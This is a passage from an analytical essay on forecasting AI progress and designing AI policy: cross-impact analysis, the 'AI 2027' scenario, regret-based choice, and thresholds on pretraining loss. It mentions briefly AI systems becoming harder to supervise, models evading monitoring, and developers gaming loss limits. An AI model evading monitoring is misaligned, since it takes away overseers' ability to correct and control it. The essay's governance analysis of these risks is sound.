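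The models also need to differ in their assumptions. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) notes that GATE and an earlier model by Tom Davidson estimate the computation needed for AGI by the same method as Bio Anchors. If that method is wrong, all three will be wrong, and averaging them won't help. An ensemble also can't correct for something that every model leaves out, for example if none of them includes voters.

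A weighted average may also hide the most useful information. In the example, the 22% averages one model in which very fast growth is likely with two in which it isn't. Genewein and colleagues therefore want forecasters to look for thresholds that distinguish the scenarios. One candidate is OpenAI's pretraining loss at the end of 2027, since a backlog of old research and a lasting acceleration would lead to clearly different values.

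### Asking what would follow if something else happened

People can make conditional forecasts without equations. In 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 8 people with experience of AI research or AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters. The main question was how likely it was that, in some two-year period before 2029, effective compute would grow by at least as large a factor as it did in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. For example, if effective compute grew tenfold a year over those six years, it would have to grow an average of a thousandfold a year over the two-year period.

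The participants then answered again on the assumption that AI had reached various standards in AI research by 2027.

| Assumption | Experts' median | Superforecasters' median |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 8% |
| AI beats human researchers at open-ended projects that take a month | 20.5% | 18% |
| AI beats people at the day-long tasks in RE-Bench | Little change | Little change |
| A panel of experts agrees that AI can replace human researchers | Above 50% | Some much more sceptical |

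RE-Bench made little difference because many participants already expected AI to pass it. The month-long projects brought the two groups almost together. For one consistent person, the answers must satisfy

P(acceleration) = P(C) × P(acceleration if C) + P(not C) × P(acceleration if not C)

where C is the assumed event. Someone who answers 8% without the assumption and 18% with it can give C a probability of at most 8/18, or 44%. Someone who moves only from 20% to 20.5% either already expects C or thinks it matters little, and the two answers don't show which. Group medians need not obey the rule exactly, so this is only a rough guide to what the groups believed.

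The survey also asked about four extreme events, including world energy consumption doubling or halving within a year. The experts' median was above 18% for every event, while the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Both groups gave higher estimates when they assumed a threefold or tenfold acceleration, but this did not close the gap. Most experts took a threefold acceleration to imply AGI, and expected AGI to change energy use enormously. Superforecasters expected physical limits and human intervention to prevent this. The survey therefore showed that the groups disagreed mainly about how AI progress would affect society, which a single question about catastrophe would not have shown.

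The medians are fragile because there were only 18 participants, some of whom disagreed by several orders of magnitude. The main question is also hard to grade. No benchmark covers such different models, so equal performance is defined by the judgement of a hypothetical expert panel. METR found signs that some participants had understood the question differently.

Conditional probabilities do not establish causes. AI that can do a month of research might cause faster progress, but both could also result from a large increase in computing power. In that case, a government that stopped companies from using AI for research might slow progress much less than the conditional forecast suggests.

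Someone also has to choose the conditions. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, asked experts to build networks of questions whose answers would change their forecasts most. People with different views find different questions informative. In *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, forecasters worried about AI mostly chose questions about alignment research, while sceptics chose questions about lethal technologies and demonstrations of harmful AI. *All forecasting is conditional forecasting* makes the related point that people who disagree often break a problem into different parts. A survey written by one side may therefore leave out the interaction that the other considers most important.

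### Cross-impact analysis

In 1966, Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer developed a method for dealing with many conditional probabilities at once. Their first version was a promotional board game for Kaiser Aluminum. Each card described a future event, and players rolled a twenty-sided die to decide whether it happened. If it did, they turned the card over and read how the event changed the probabilities of the others.

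Suppose a forecaster considers two events: A is "an AI company automates most of its research by 2030" and B is "a major government limits the size of training runs by 2030". The forecaster judges that P(A) = 0.4, P(B) = 0.3 and P(B given A) = 0.5. The probability that both happen is then 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20, and the probability that B happens without A is 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.10. Dividing 0.10 by P(not A), which is 0.6, gives P(B given not A) of about 0.17.

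| Outcome | With the interaction | If A and B were independent |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Automation only | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| Limits only | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| Neither | 0.50 | 0.42 |

Two separate forecasts would not have shown the two-thirds increase in the probability that both events happen. The method also catches some contradictions. P(B given A) can't be higher than P(B)/P(A) = 0.3/0.4 = 0.75, because A and B can't happen together more often than B happens at all. A forecaster who says 0.8 must change at least one of the three judgements.

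For a longer list of events, Gordon (1994), in *Cross-Impact Method*, describes how a computer plays the game:

1. It picks an event at random and decides by a random number whether the event happens.
2. It adjusts the odds of every other event. In the invented example, A raises the odds of B from 0.3/0.7 to 0.5/0.5, so it multiplies them by 2.3.
3. It repeats this until it has decided every event, then starts again, often thousands of times.

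Each event's new probability is the share of runs in which it happens. A user can also make one event certain and see how the probabilities of the others change, which gives a rough test of a policy.

The number of judgements grows quickly with the number of events. Ten events need 10 initial probabilities and 90 pairwise conditionals, and forty events need 1,560 conditionals. Gordon warns that "the chances for falling asleep before completion are high". Half of the conditionals are redundant in principle, since P(A given B) can be calculated from P(A), P(B) and P(B given A) (it is 0.67 in the example), but forecasters can use them to check for contradictions. The 90 conditionals describe only pairs of events. The full joint distribution for ten events covers 1,024 possible combinations and needs 1,023 separate probabilities.

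Pairwise conditional forecasts can miss an interaction completely. Suppose two governments each have an independent 50% chance of restricting AI, and a trade dispute breaks out if exactly one of them does. Knowing what one government did leaves the chance of a dispute at 50%, so every pair of events looks unrelated. But anyone who knows what both governments did can predict with certainty whether a dispute will break out.

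A more serious problem is that Gordon's own example, about the chemical industry, confuses causal effects with conditional probabilities. In the example, a large increase in the use of plastics raises the probability of government intervention from 20% to 30%, while government intervention lowers the probability of that increase from 15% to 10%. Both judgements make sense as statements about causes, but they contradict each other as conditional probabilities, because if intervention is more common in futures with more plastics, more plastics must also be more common in futures with intervention. AI progress and regulation may have the same relationship, with progress leading to rules that then slow it down. To represent this, forecasters would have to give the events dates, such as progress by 2028, rules by 2029 and further progress by 2030.

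The simulation in the example also produces smaller effects than the experts estimated. They judged that moving much of chemical research to computers would cut the probability of declining returns on conventional research from 20% to 5%. When the simulation treated the move as certain, the probability fell only to 13%, about half as far. The other effects are also roughly halved. The random order of events probably explains this, since in half of the runs the simulation determines whether returns decline before the move to computers can have an effect.

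Gordon acknowledges that nobody has shown conditional judgements to be more accurate than ordinary ones. The main benefit of the exercise may be that people have to notice when their beliefs conflict.

### Scenarios and tabletop exercises

A scenario can include interactions among any number of events because it describes a single course of history. "AI 2027" is the most elaborate example about AI. It was written forward, one period at a time, with each period describing what would happen after the last, until it reached an ending. That draft was then discarded, and the scenario was written again in the same way. A second, more hopeful ending, which branches off from the first, was added later.

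In the story, China steals an advanced model from the leading American company. The theft intensifies the race between the two countries, and the American government gives the company more support. By then, the company is using its AI for more and more of its research, and its staff find each new model harder to supervise. A table of pairwise probabilities would not show how the theft, the race and the loss of supervision combine.

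The story's timing draws on a numerical model in *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), which estimates when an AI company will have a "superhuman coder" that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, but much faster and more cheaply. One of its two methods starts from an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes in March 2025 and a central doubling time of 4.5 months. The table leaves out the smaller adjustments.

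| Time horizon needed | Every doubling takes 4.5 months | Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months of work (Jurkovic) | Late 2028 | August 2027 |
| 10 years of work (Lifland) | Spring 2031 | Spring 2028 |

The same data can therefore give dates almost four years apart, depending on two judgements that nobody can yet check. Lifland's 80% range for the horizon needed ran from one month to 1,200 years. The forecasters later found a bug in the code for their other method that had shifted its median by about nine months. Both methods assume no war, pandemic, large disruption to chip supplies or deliberate slowdown, so they exclude many of the interactions that could change the date. The forecasters used their judgement to account for some of these in a separate overall forecast.

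The authors also ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which players act as governments, companies and sometimes the AI systems themselves. A facilitator describes the situation, the players choose their moves, and the facilitator decides the outcome before the next round. The exercises can reveal reactions that a single writer would not have thought of, because each player has different interests to protect.

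Exercises like these are much more useful for finding possible outcomes than for estimating how likely they are. An outcome with a 5% chance of occurring in any one game has a 72% chance of appearing at least once in 25 independent games. But if an outcome appears in 5 of the 25 games, its true frequency could be from about 9% to 39%. Even that range is valid only if the players behave as real leaders would and the facilitator judges their moves correctly.

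The main objection to detailed scenarios is that detail makes an improbable story persuasive. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked two groups of professional forecasters about the following year. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations. The other estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and relations would then be suspended. The second group's estimate was more than three times as high, although its event also required a suspension of relations and so could not be more likely. A story with ten steps, each 80% likely given the ones before, has only an 11% chance of being entirely right.

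"AI 2027" replies that its story was never expected to come true in every detail, and that the hope was only that it would "rhyme with reality". It describes its forecast as highly uncertain, and says events in 2027 could happen up to about five times slower or faster than in the story. It compares the exercise with the war games in which the American military plays out a conflict over Taiwan, and argues that writing out the whole sequence brought up questions and connections that would otherwise have been missed.

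This is a good defence of writing scenarios, but readers can still mistake the story, or just the date in its title, for a forecast. At publication, Jurkovic's overall median for the arrival of the superhuman coder was 2028, Lifland's was 2030 and that of a group of professional forecasters was 2033. The story has it arriving in 2027, which was one of the most likely single years in the models but earlier than all three medians, so the forecasters themselves thought it was probably too early.

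### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems can now do much of this forecasting work themselves. Metaculus compares a team of the best AI systems with a team of professional forecasters. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) describes earlier rounds with about ten professionals and around 100 questions. Ben Wilson reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the professionals led by only 0.26 points per question from May to August 2026, a statistical tie. Their lead had been 20 points in spring 2025. In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and AI systems. No AI had won it before, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026).

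People disagree about how much further this progress can go. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* describes Daniel Reeves's argument that human forecasters may already be close to the limit. In a 2010 study he co-wrote, prediction markets beat simple statistical models of sports results and film earnings by only 3% to 6%. If the remaining error is due to chance, better forecasters will improve on these results only slightly.

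The blog's author, Scott Alexander, who also helped write "AI 2027", replies that sports leagues deliberately keep their contests even. The evidence comes from Brier scores, which measure the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the result (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. The markets improved on this by about 0.04 for sports, but professional forecasters on Metaculus improve on it by 0.13, so world events must be more predictable than sport. Alexander then uses three analogies to estimate how well the best possible AI forecaster would score, on a scale where professionals score 35 and perfection is 100.

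| If the best AI's lead over the best people matches | Score | Average probability for an event that does happen, when the market says 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction markets' lead over simple models | 56 | 54% |
| A top forecasting team's lead over professional forecasters | 65 | 56% |
| Chess programs' lead over human champions | 85 | 62% |

These figures are very rough, and Alexander gives only about 70% odds that AI will far surpass the best people. Reeves's evidence is a weak guide to geopolitics, so Alexander's argument is stronger on short questions about world events. He is less convincing when he suggests that a sufficiently brilliant forecaster could know almost everything about whether AI will take most jobs by 2050. The outcome depends partly on elections, laws, and how people react to forecasts of job losses.

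Tests of AI forecasters also cover few of the questions that matter here. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) notes that benchmarks have included questions about podcast rankings and chess players' ratings. It also describes the problem of foreknowledge, where an AI tested on past events may already have information about the results.

*Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026) avoids most of that problem. It gave language models researchers' published plans for economic experiments and compared the forecasts with results released after the models' training data ended. The forecasts were more accurate than guessing zero or using the average effect in other papers, and the models' stated ranges contained the true result about as often as they should have. But experiments change one thing and compare the result with a control group, so the study is good evidence that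 AI can forecast first-order effects but little evidence about whether it can forecast interactions.

AI forecasters could still remove the main practical obstacle to cross-impact analysis. A language model can answer 90 conditional questions in minutes, or the 1,023 needed for the full distribution. Checking the answers is harder, because a conditional forecast can be graded directly only if its condition comes true. If each condition has a 10% chance, about nine in ten forecasts would never be graded directly.

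### Which interactions each method can find

| Method | Interactions it can reveal | What it assumes away |
|---|---|---|
| GATE | Loops between investment, automation and growth | Rival companies, elections, AI beyond human tasks |
| Several weighted models | Whether a result depends on one model's structure | Anything that all the models omit |
| Conditional survey | How one named event changes another, and where people disagree | Conditions nobody asked about |
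| Cross-impact analysis | Links between any two events on a list, and chains of such links | Triples, and usually the order of events |
| Written scenario | Combinations of many events in a particular order | Every other course of events |
| Tabletop exercise | Reactions of opponents that a planner did not expect | Anyone without a player |
| AI forecasters | Any interaction that someone puts into a question | Nothing in principle, but their accuracy on interactions is untested |

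GATE could not have predicted the backlash against data centres in autumn 2026, because its planner does not answer to voters. A survey or cross-impact table could have included the backlash only if someone had already thought of local ballot measures. A tabletop exercise in which one player represented voters with rising electricity bills would have had a better chance of revealing it.

Forecasters can also use one method to fill a gap in another. Gordon recommends putting cross-impact tables inside simulation models, as John Stover did in 1975 for Uruguay's economy. Modellers could add a ban on data centre construction to GATE in the same way, with a probability that rises as more data centres open. In runs where the ban occurs, it would cut investment. The results would depend heavily on how quickly the probability rises, and the only evidence on that so far is a single election.

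## Methods for deciding when the interactions cannot be forecast

A government that must choose an AI policy this year has to do so before anyone has measured the returns to research or how strongly voters will react to data centres. It can look for a policy that does tolerably well whatever those numbers are, or one that it can change when a measurable quantity passes a set value.

### Robust decision making

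Analysts usually predict the future first and then pick the policy that would do best in it. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, reversed the order in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). In their method, robust decision making, analysts start with a policy and search for the futures in which it fails:

1. They list what is uncertain and choose a plausible range for each item.
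2. A computer simulates the policy in hundreds or thousands of combinations of those values.
3. The analysts look for conditions that the failures have in common.
4. They revise the policy to do better under those conditions, run it again, and check what the revision costs in the other futures.

Varying a number is much easier than estimating it. Thirty years of data is too little to estimate 175 coefficients, but a computer can try every combination of low, middle and high values for ten uncertain quantities in 59,049 runs.

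RAND researchers used the method with the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a water supplier in southern California. The agency's long-term plan failed mainly when three changes happened together: the region became drier, less rain soaked into the groundwater, and climate change cut the supply of imported water. The researchers found this interaction without knowing how likely it was. Versions of the plan that let the agency add measures later if supplies ran short failed in fewer runs.

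The search covers only what the simulation contains. GATE, for example, has no voters, so a search using it would not show that a policy fails because of voters.

### Choosing by regret

Suppose a government is considering three policies. Policy X sets no limits on AI, Policy Y sets strict limits immediately, and Policy Z starts with light rules that the government can tighten later. The payoffs in this example are invented.

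| Policy | AI improves slowly | AI keeps its present pace | Progress explodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| X (no limits) | 10 | 2 | −8 |
| Y (strict limits) | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Z (adjustable) | 8 | 3 | 0 |

A policy's regret in a given future is the best payoff available in that future minus the policy's own payoff. The best payoffs are 10, 4 and 1.

| Policy | Regret if slow | Regret if present pace | Regret if explosive | Largest regret |
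|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0 | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| Y | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Z | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

A government that wants to minimize its largest possible regret chooses Z, and it doesn't need probabilities to do so. Z is not the best policy in any of the three futures, so a government that knew which future was coming would never choose it.

The choice depends heavily on which futures the government considers. Suppose there is a fourth future, in which progress explodes before the government can tighten the rules, and the payoffs are −8 for X, 1 for Y and −6 for Z. The largest regret for Z rises to 7, while for Y it is still 4, so the government should now choose Y. Adding a policy can also change the result. If a fourth policy has payoffs of −5, 0 and 10 in the original three futures, the largest regrets become 18 for X, 9 for Y, 10 for Z and 15 for the new policy. The government should then choose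 Y instead of Z, even though it would not choose the new policy itself.

Ignoring probabilities can also be wasteful. If slow progress has a 90% chance and the other two futures 5% each, X has an average payoff of 8.7 and Z only 7.35. A government that chose Z would give up about 15% of the average payoff to guard against an unlikely disaster. That may be reasonable, but the regret table doesn't show this loss.

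Analysts can reduce this problem by working out afterwards which probabilities would make each policy the best choice. If the other two futures are equally likely, Z has the highest average payoff whenever the chance of slow progress is between 33% and 69%. X is better above that range, and Y is better below it. People who can't agree on a probability may still agree that it falls within a range that wide.

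### Indicators and thresholds

Policy Z works only if the government knows when to tighten the rules. The government therefore needs an indicator that someone can measure regularly and a threshold at which it will act. A first-order quantity such as training compute is a better indicator than "social disruption" because people can agree on its value.

The government should also decide in advance what it will do when the threshold is reached. A company that has just spent billions of dollars on a model has a strong reason to argue that the threshold was too low, and that argument is harder to win if the government's response is already fixed.

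Both parts still need regular revision. The AI Futures Project planned to update its forecasts every quarter. In April 2026 Kokotajlo reported that Eli Lifland, one of the group's forecasters, had moved his median date for the automation of programming from early 2032 to mid-2030 in three months. A safety programme timed to the January forecast would have been about a year and a half too slow by the April forecast. The dates for revision should be fixed too, because a threshold does not bind people who can revise it whenever they like.

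Some preparations are worth making before anyone agrees on a threshold. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for slowing automated AI development. They say it is hard to predict how much automated research will speed up progress, and that competition discourages any one company or country from slowing down alone. Their request doesn't depend on a forecast of that speedup. A government that builds the tools may spend money on something it never needs, but without them it couldn't slow automated AI development if it had to.

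### Limits on pretraining loss

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed an indicator of this kind. As Kaplan summarises the plan, AI companies would adopt common limits based on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text, and on other measurements. No company would cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached an agreed milestone. Eight days later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called more broadly for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) describes the plan as requiring safeguards before each step up.

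Loss has a practical advantage over test scores because developers can often predict it from smaller training runs, so a limit on loss could stop a run before it starts. Loss also reflects improvements in algorithms, which a limit on compute misses. Mowshowitz quotes a METR employee who for this reason considers loss a much better basis for limits than compute, though not necessarily the right one.

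Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the data but raised three objections, which 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026) sets out:

- **It misses later training.** Reinforcement learning can make a model much more capable while its pretraining loss stays the same.
- **Companies can game it.** A developer could change its training so that the measured loss got worse but the finished model was no weaker. Kaplan thinks this would cost almost nothing.
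- **It would shift effort to reinforcement learning.** Kaplan considers that stage more likely to produce behaviour that people did not intend. Anthropic has thousands of training environments for it, and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* quantifies the first objection. It covers reasoning models whose weights anyone can download. Among those with the same pretraining loss, scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose 52% as fast as the best scores in the whole group, with a 95% range of 35% to 75%. If the same were true of the leading companies, a limit on loss would at best roughly halve the speed of progress. Two years under the limit would still bring about as much progress as one year does now, or between 8 and 18 months' worth using the full range.

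Ivanov doubts that the result will carry over to a world with a limit, and Kaplan's third objection explains why it might not. The companies in the data faced no limit, and the estimate holds their behaviour fixed. But if pretraining were capped, they would probably put more people and chips into later training, and models at a fixed loss would then improve faster than 52%.

Kaplan would keep loss as an indicator but also track what fully trained models can do, how well they can evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. The last is closest to what people fear but also the hardest to measure. METR's estimate for Anthropic took weeks of work inside the company and still had a wide margin of error.

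### How much time a delay buys

Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that Anthropic has itself delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones. Amodei, its chief executive, wants the law to require a longer wait, initially 60 to 90 days.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. Research continues during the six weeks, so Anthropic can probably start the run in January with a better recipe. Lorica notes that Anthropic made the same point against limits on pretraining, that companies could use the time to find better ways to train.

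The estimate covers only the delay to AI capabilities, not the speed of safety work. Anthropic said it wanted the time to improve security and alignment, and its staff get six weeks for that before this model exists. Whether six weeks is enough depends on how fast that work goes.

A waiting period has a larger effect because it applies to every new model. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same AI Futures Project model to estimate the delay to superintelligence. The first two columns of results are Lifland's medians.

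| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days (Lifland: 60 to 90) | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days |

The two sets of estimates agree fairly well, but they come from one model and would share any error in it. Lifland also assumed, generously, that the longer wait would start in January 2027 and cover every small improvement. Gould and Bostock explain that the delays are short because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. Amodei argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but on these figures his waiting period would not add that much time.

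Regardless of such estimates, a wait would keep research effort from becoming infinite in the simple model of the feedback loop. Effort can become infinite in that model because every improvement in software immediately speeds up research. If researchers could use only software at least 60 days old, effort over the next 60 days would depend entirely on existing software, so it couldn't become infinite in that period or, by the same reasoning, in any later one. Growth could still become extremely fast, but regulators would know which models would be doing the research for the next 60 days and could test them. Amodei's proposal is weaker because it covers only new frontier models, so other improvements in software could still take effect immediately.

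Lifland prefers capping the compute that companies use for AI research to blocking models that reach certain capabilities. A regulator can count chips, but he thinks a capability rule cannot at present avoid contested judgements about which models are too dangerous. The effect of a cap is also uncertain. If research speed is proportional to compute raised to the power 0.45, as in Tadepalli's model, halving compute would slow progress only to 73% of its former speed.

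### How much warning a threshold gives

An alarm is useful only if it leaves enough time to act. For pretraining loss, the warning time is

warning time = (loss at the threshold − loss at the danger point)/(fall in loss per year)

Nobody knows where the danger point is. This example assumes that it is 0.70, the start of the range in which OpenAI expects further "transformative capabilities", and that a company needs six months to prepare. The table uses the yearly falls in OpenAI's loss that Cotra and Denain measured before and after February 2026.

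| Fall in loss per year | Threshold that gives six months' warning of 0.70 | Time from 0.70 to 0.68 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.022 | 0.711 | 11 months |
| 0.156 | 0.778 | 7 weeks |

A company that set its threshold in 2025 using the old rate would have chosen 0.711. At the new rate, that threshold gives 26 days of warning instead of six months. The correct threshold for the new rate would be 0.778, which OpenAI has already passed.

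People also take time to notice that a trend has changed. METR published its analysis of the break in late November, nine months after its estimated date for the break, because OpenAI had only just released the data. Different indicators can also give different dates for the same change. Epoch AI estimates a 90% acceleration in its capability index in April 2024 and a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizons that October, so waiting for both indicators to show the change would have delayed a regulator by six months.

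The simplest protection is to set the threshold for the fastest plausible trend instead of the most likely one. This produces more early alarms, which is a drawback if each one stops valuable work. Regulators could also treat a sudden change in the trend's slope as an alarm, whatever the level. Under that rule, OpenAI's first few models of 2026 would have triggered a review.

A limit that companies may not cross is less vulnerable to a break in the trend than an alarm is. If loss falls seven times faster than expected, companies reach the limit sooner, but they still have to stop there until the safeguards are ready. The limit works only if they do stop. A company that stopped alone could soon fall behind, since the AI Futures Project put the leading American company's lead over its rivals in 2025 at two months at most.

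The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks slowing down is not enough. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he compares AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog, somewhere near the Grand Canyon, and says the driver needs to stop. Amodei's first essay seemed to propose slowing to 50, but after reading the second, Häggström thought 85 was closer to what Amodei was proposing.

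Whether he is right depends on how far the driver can see. A car needs roughly 65 metres to stop from 90 kilometres an hour and 25 metres from 50. With 40 metres of visibility, slowing to 50 would prevent the accident but slowing to 85 would not. Häggström assumes that the driver can see almost nothing, in which case no ordinary speed is safe. This assumption seems close to the truth for dangerous abilities that no model has yet shown in any form. It is less accurate for programming, where time horizons have given about a year of useful warning.

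### How an indicator can fail silently

An indicator fails silently when it stays on the safe side of its threshold while the danger it is meant to measure grows. This is worse than an obvious failure because nobody can tell from the reading alone that the indicator has stopped working. If a company stops publishing its results, everyone can at least see that they are missing.

A loss limit would have failed in this way at OpenAI. If the company had agreed in 2024 not to let its models' loss fall below 0.90, the limit would have allowed o3 but stopped GPT-4.5, which was less capable.

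Laws can have the same weakness. Caputo (2025) warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that new rules in the United States, the European Union, Britain and China largely assumed that more advanced AI would come from larger pretraining runs, just as companies were turning to reasoning models. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 fall below the compute threshold in the laws of California and New York.

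In both cases the indicator was a cause of progress, and companies found another way to make progress. Regulators can watch for this by comparing two indicators that normally move together. Anyone able to compare OpenAI's loss with its models' abilities in 2024 and 2025 would have known that loss no longer tracked ability, even without knowing why. The comparison requires data that companies have only begun to publish, and it won't help if neither indicator reflects a change.

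Gaming is harder to detect because the developer chooses what to hide. A developer might leave the kind of code that the test uses out of pretraining, then teach it to the model in a later stage. An outside evaluator could probably catch this with access to the training data, but not from the reported loss alone.

Acting when any one of several indicators passes its threshold reduces the risk of a silent failure. If each of Kaplan's four measures had a 30% chance of missing a dangerous model, and the misses were independent, all four would miss it less than 1% of the time. The misses are unlikely to be independent, however, since one new training method could defeat several measures at once. Using more indicators also makes false alarms more common. If each indicator had an independent 10% chance of a false alarm in a given year, at least one of the four would go off in 34% of years, and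 companies that had to stop work each time would soon press for higher thresholds.
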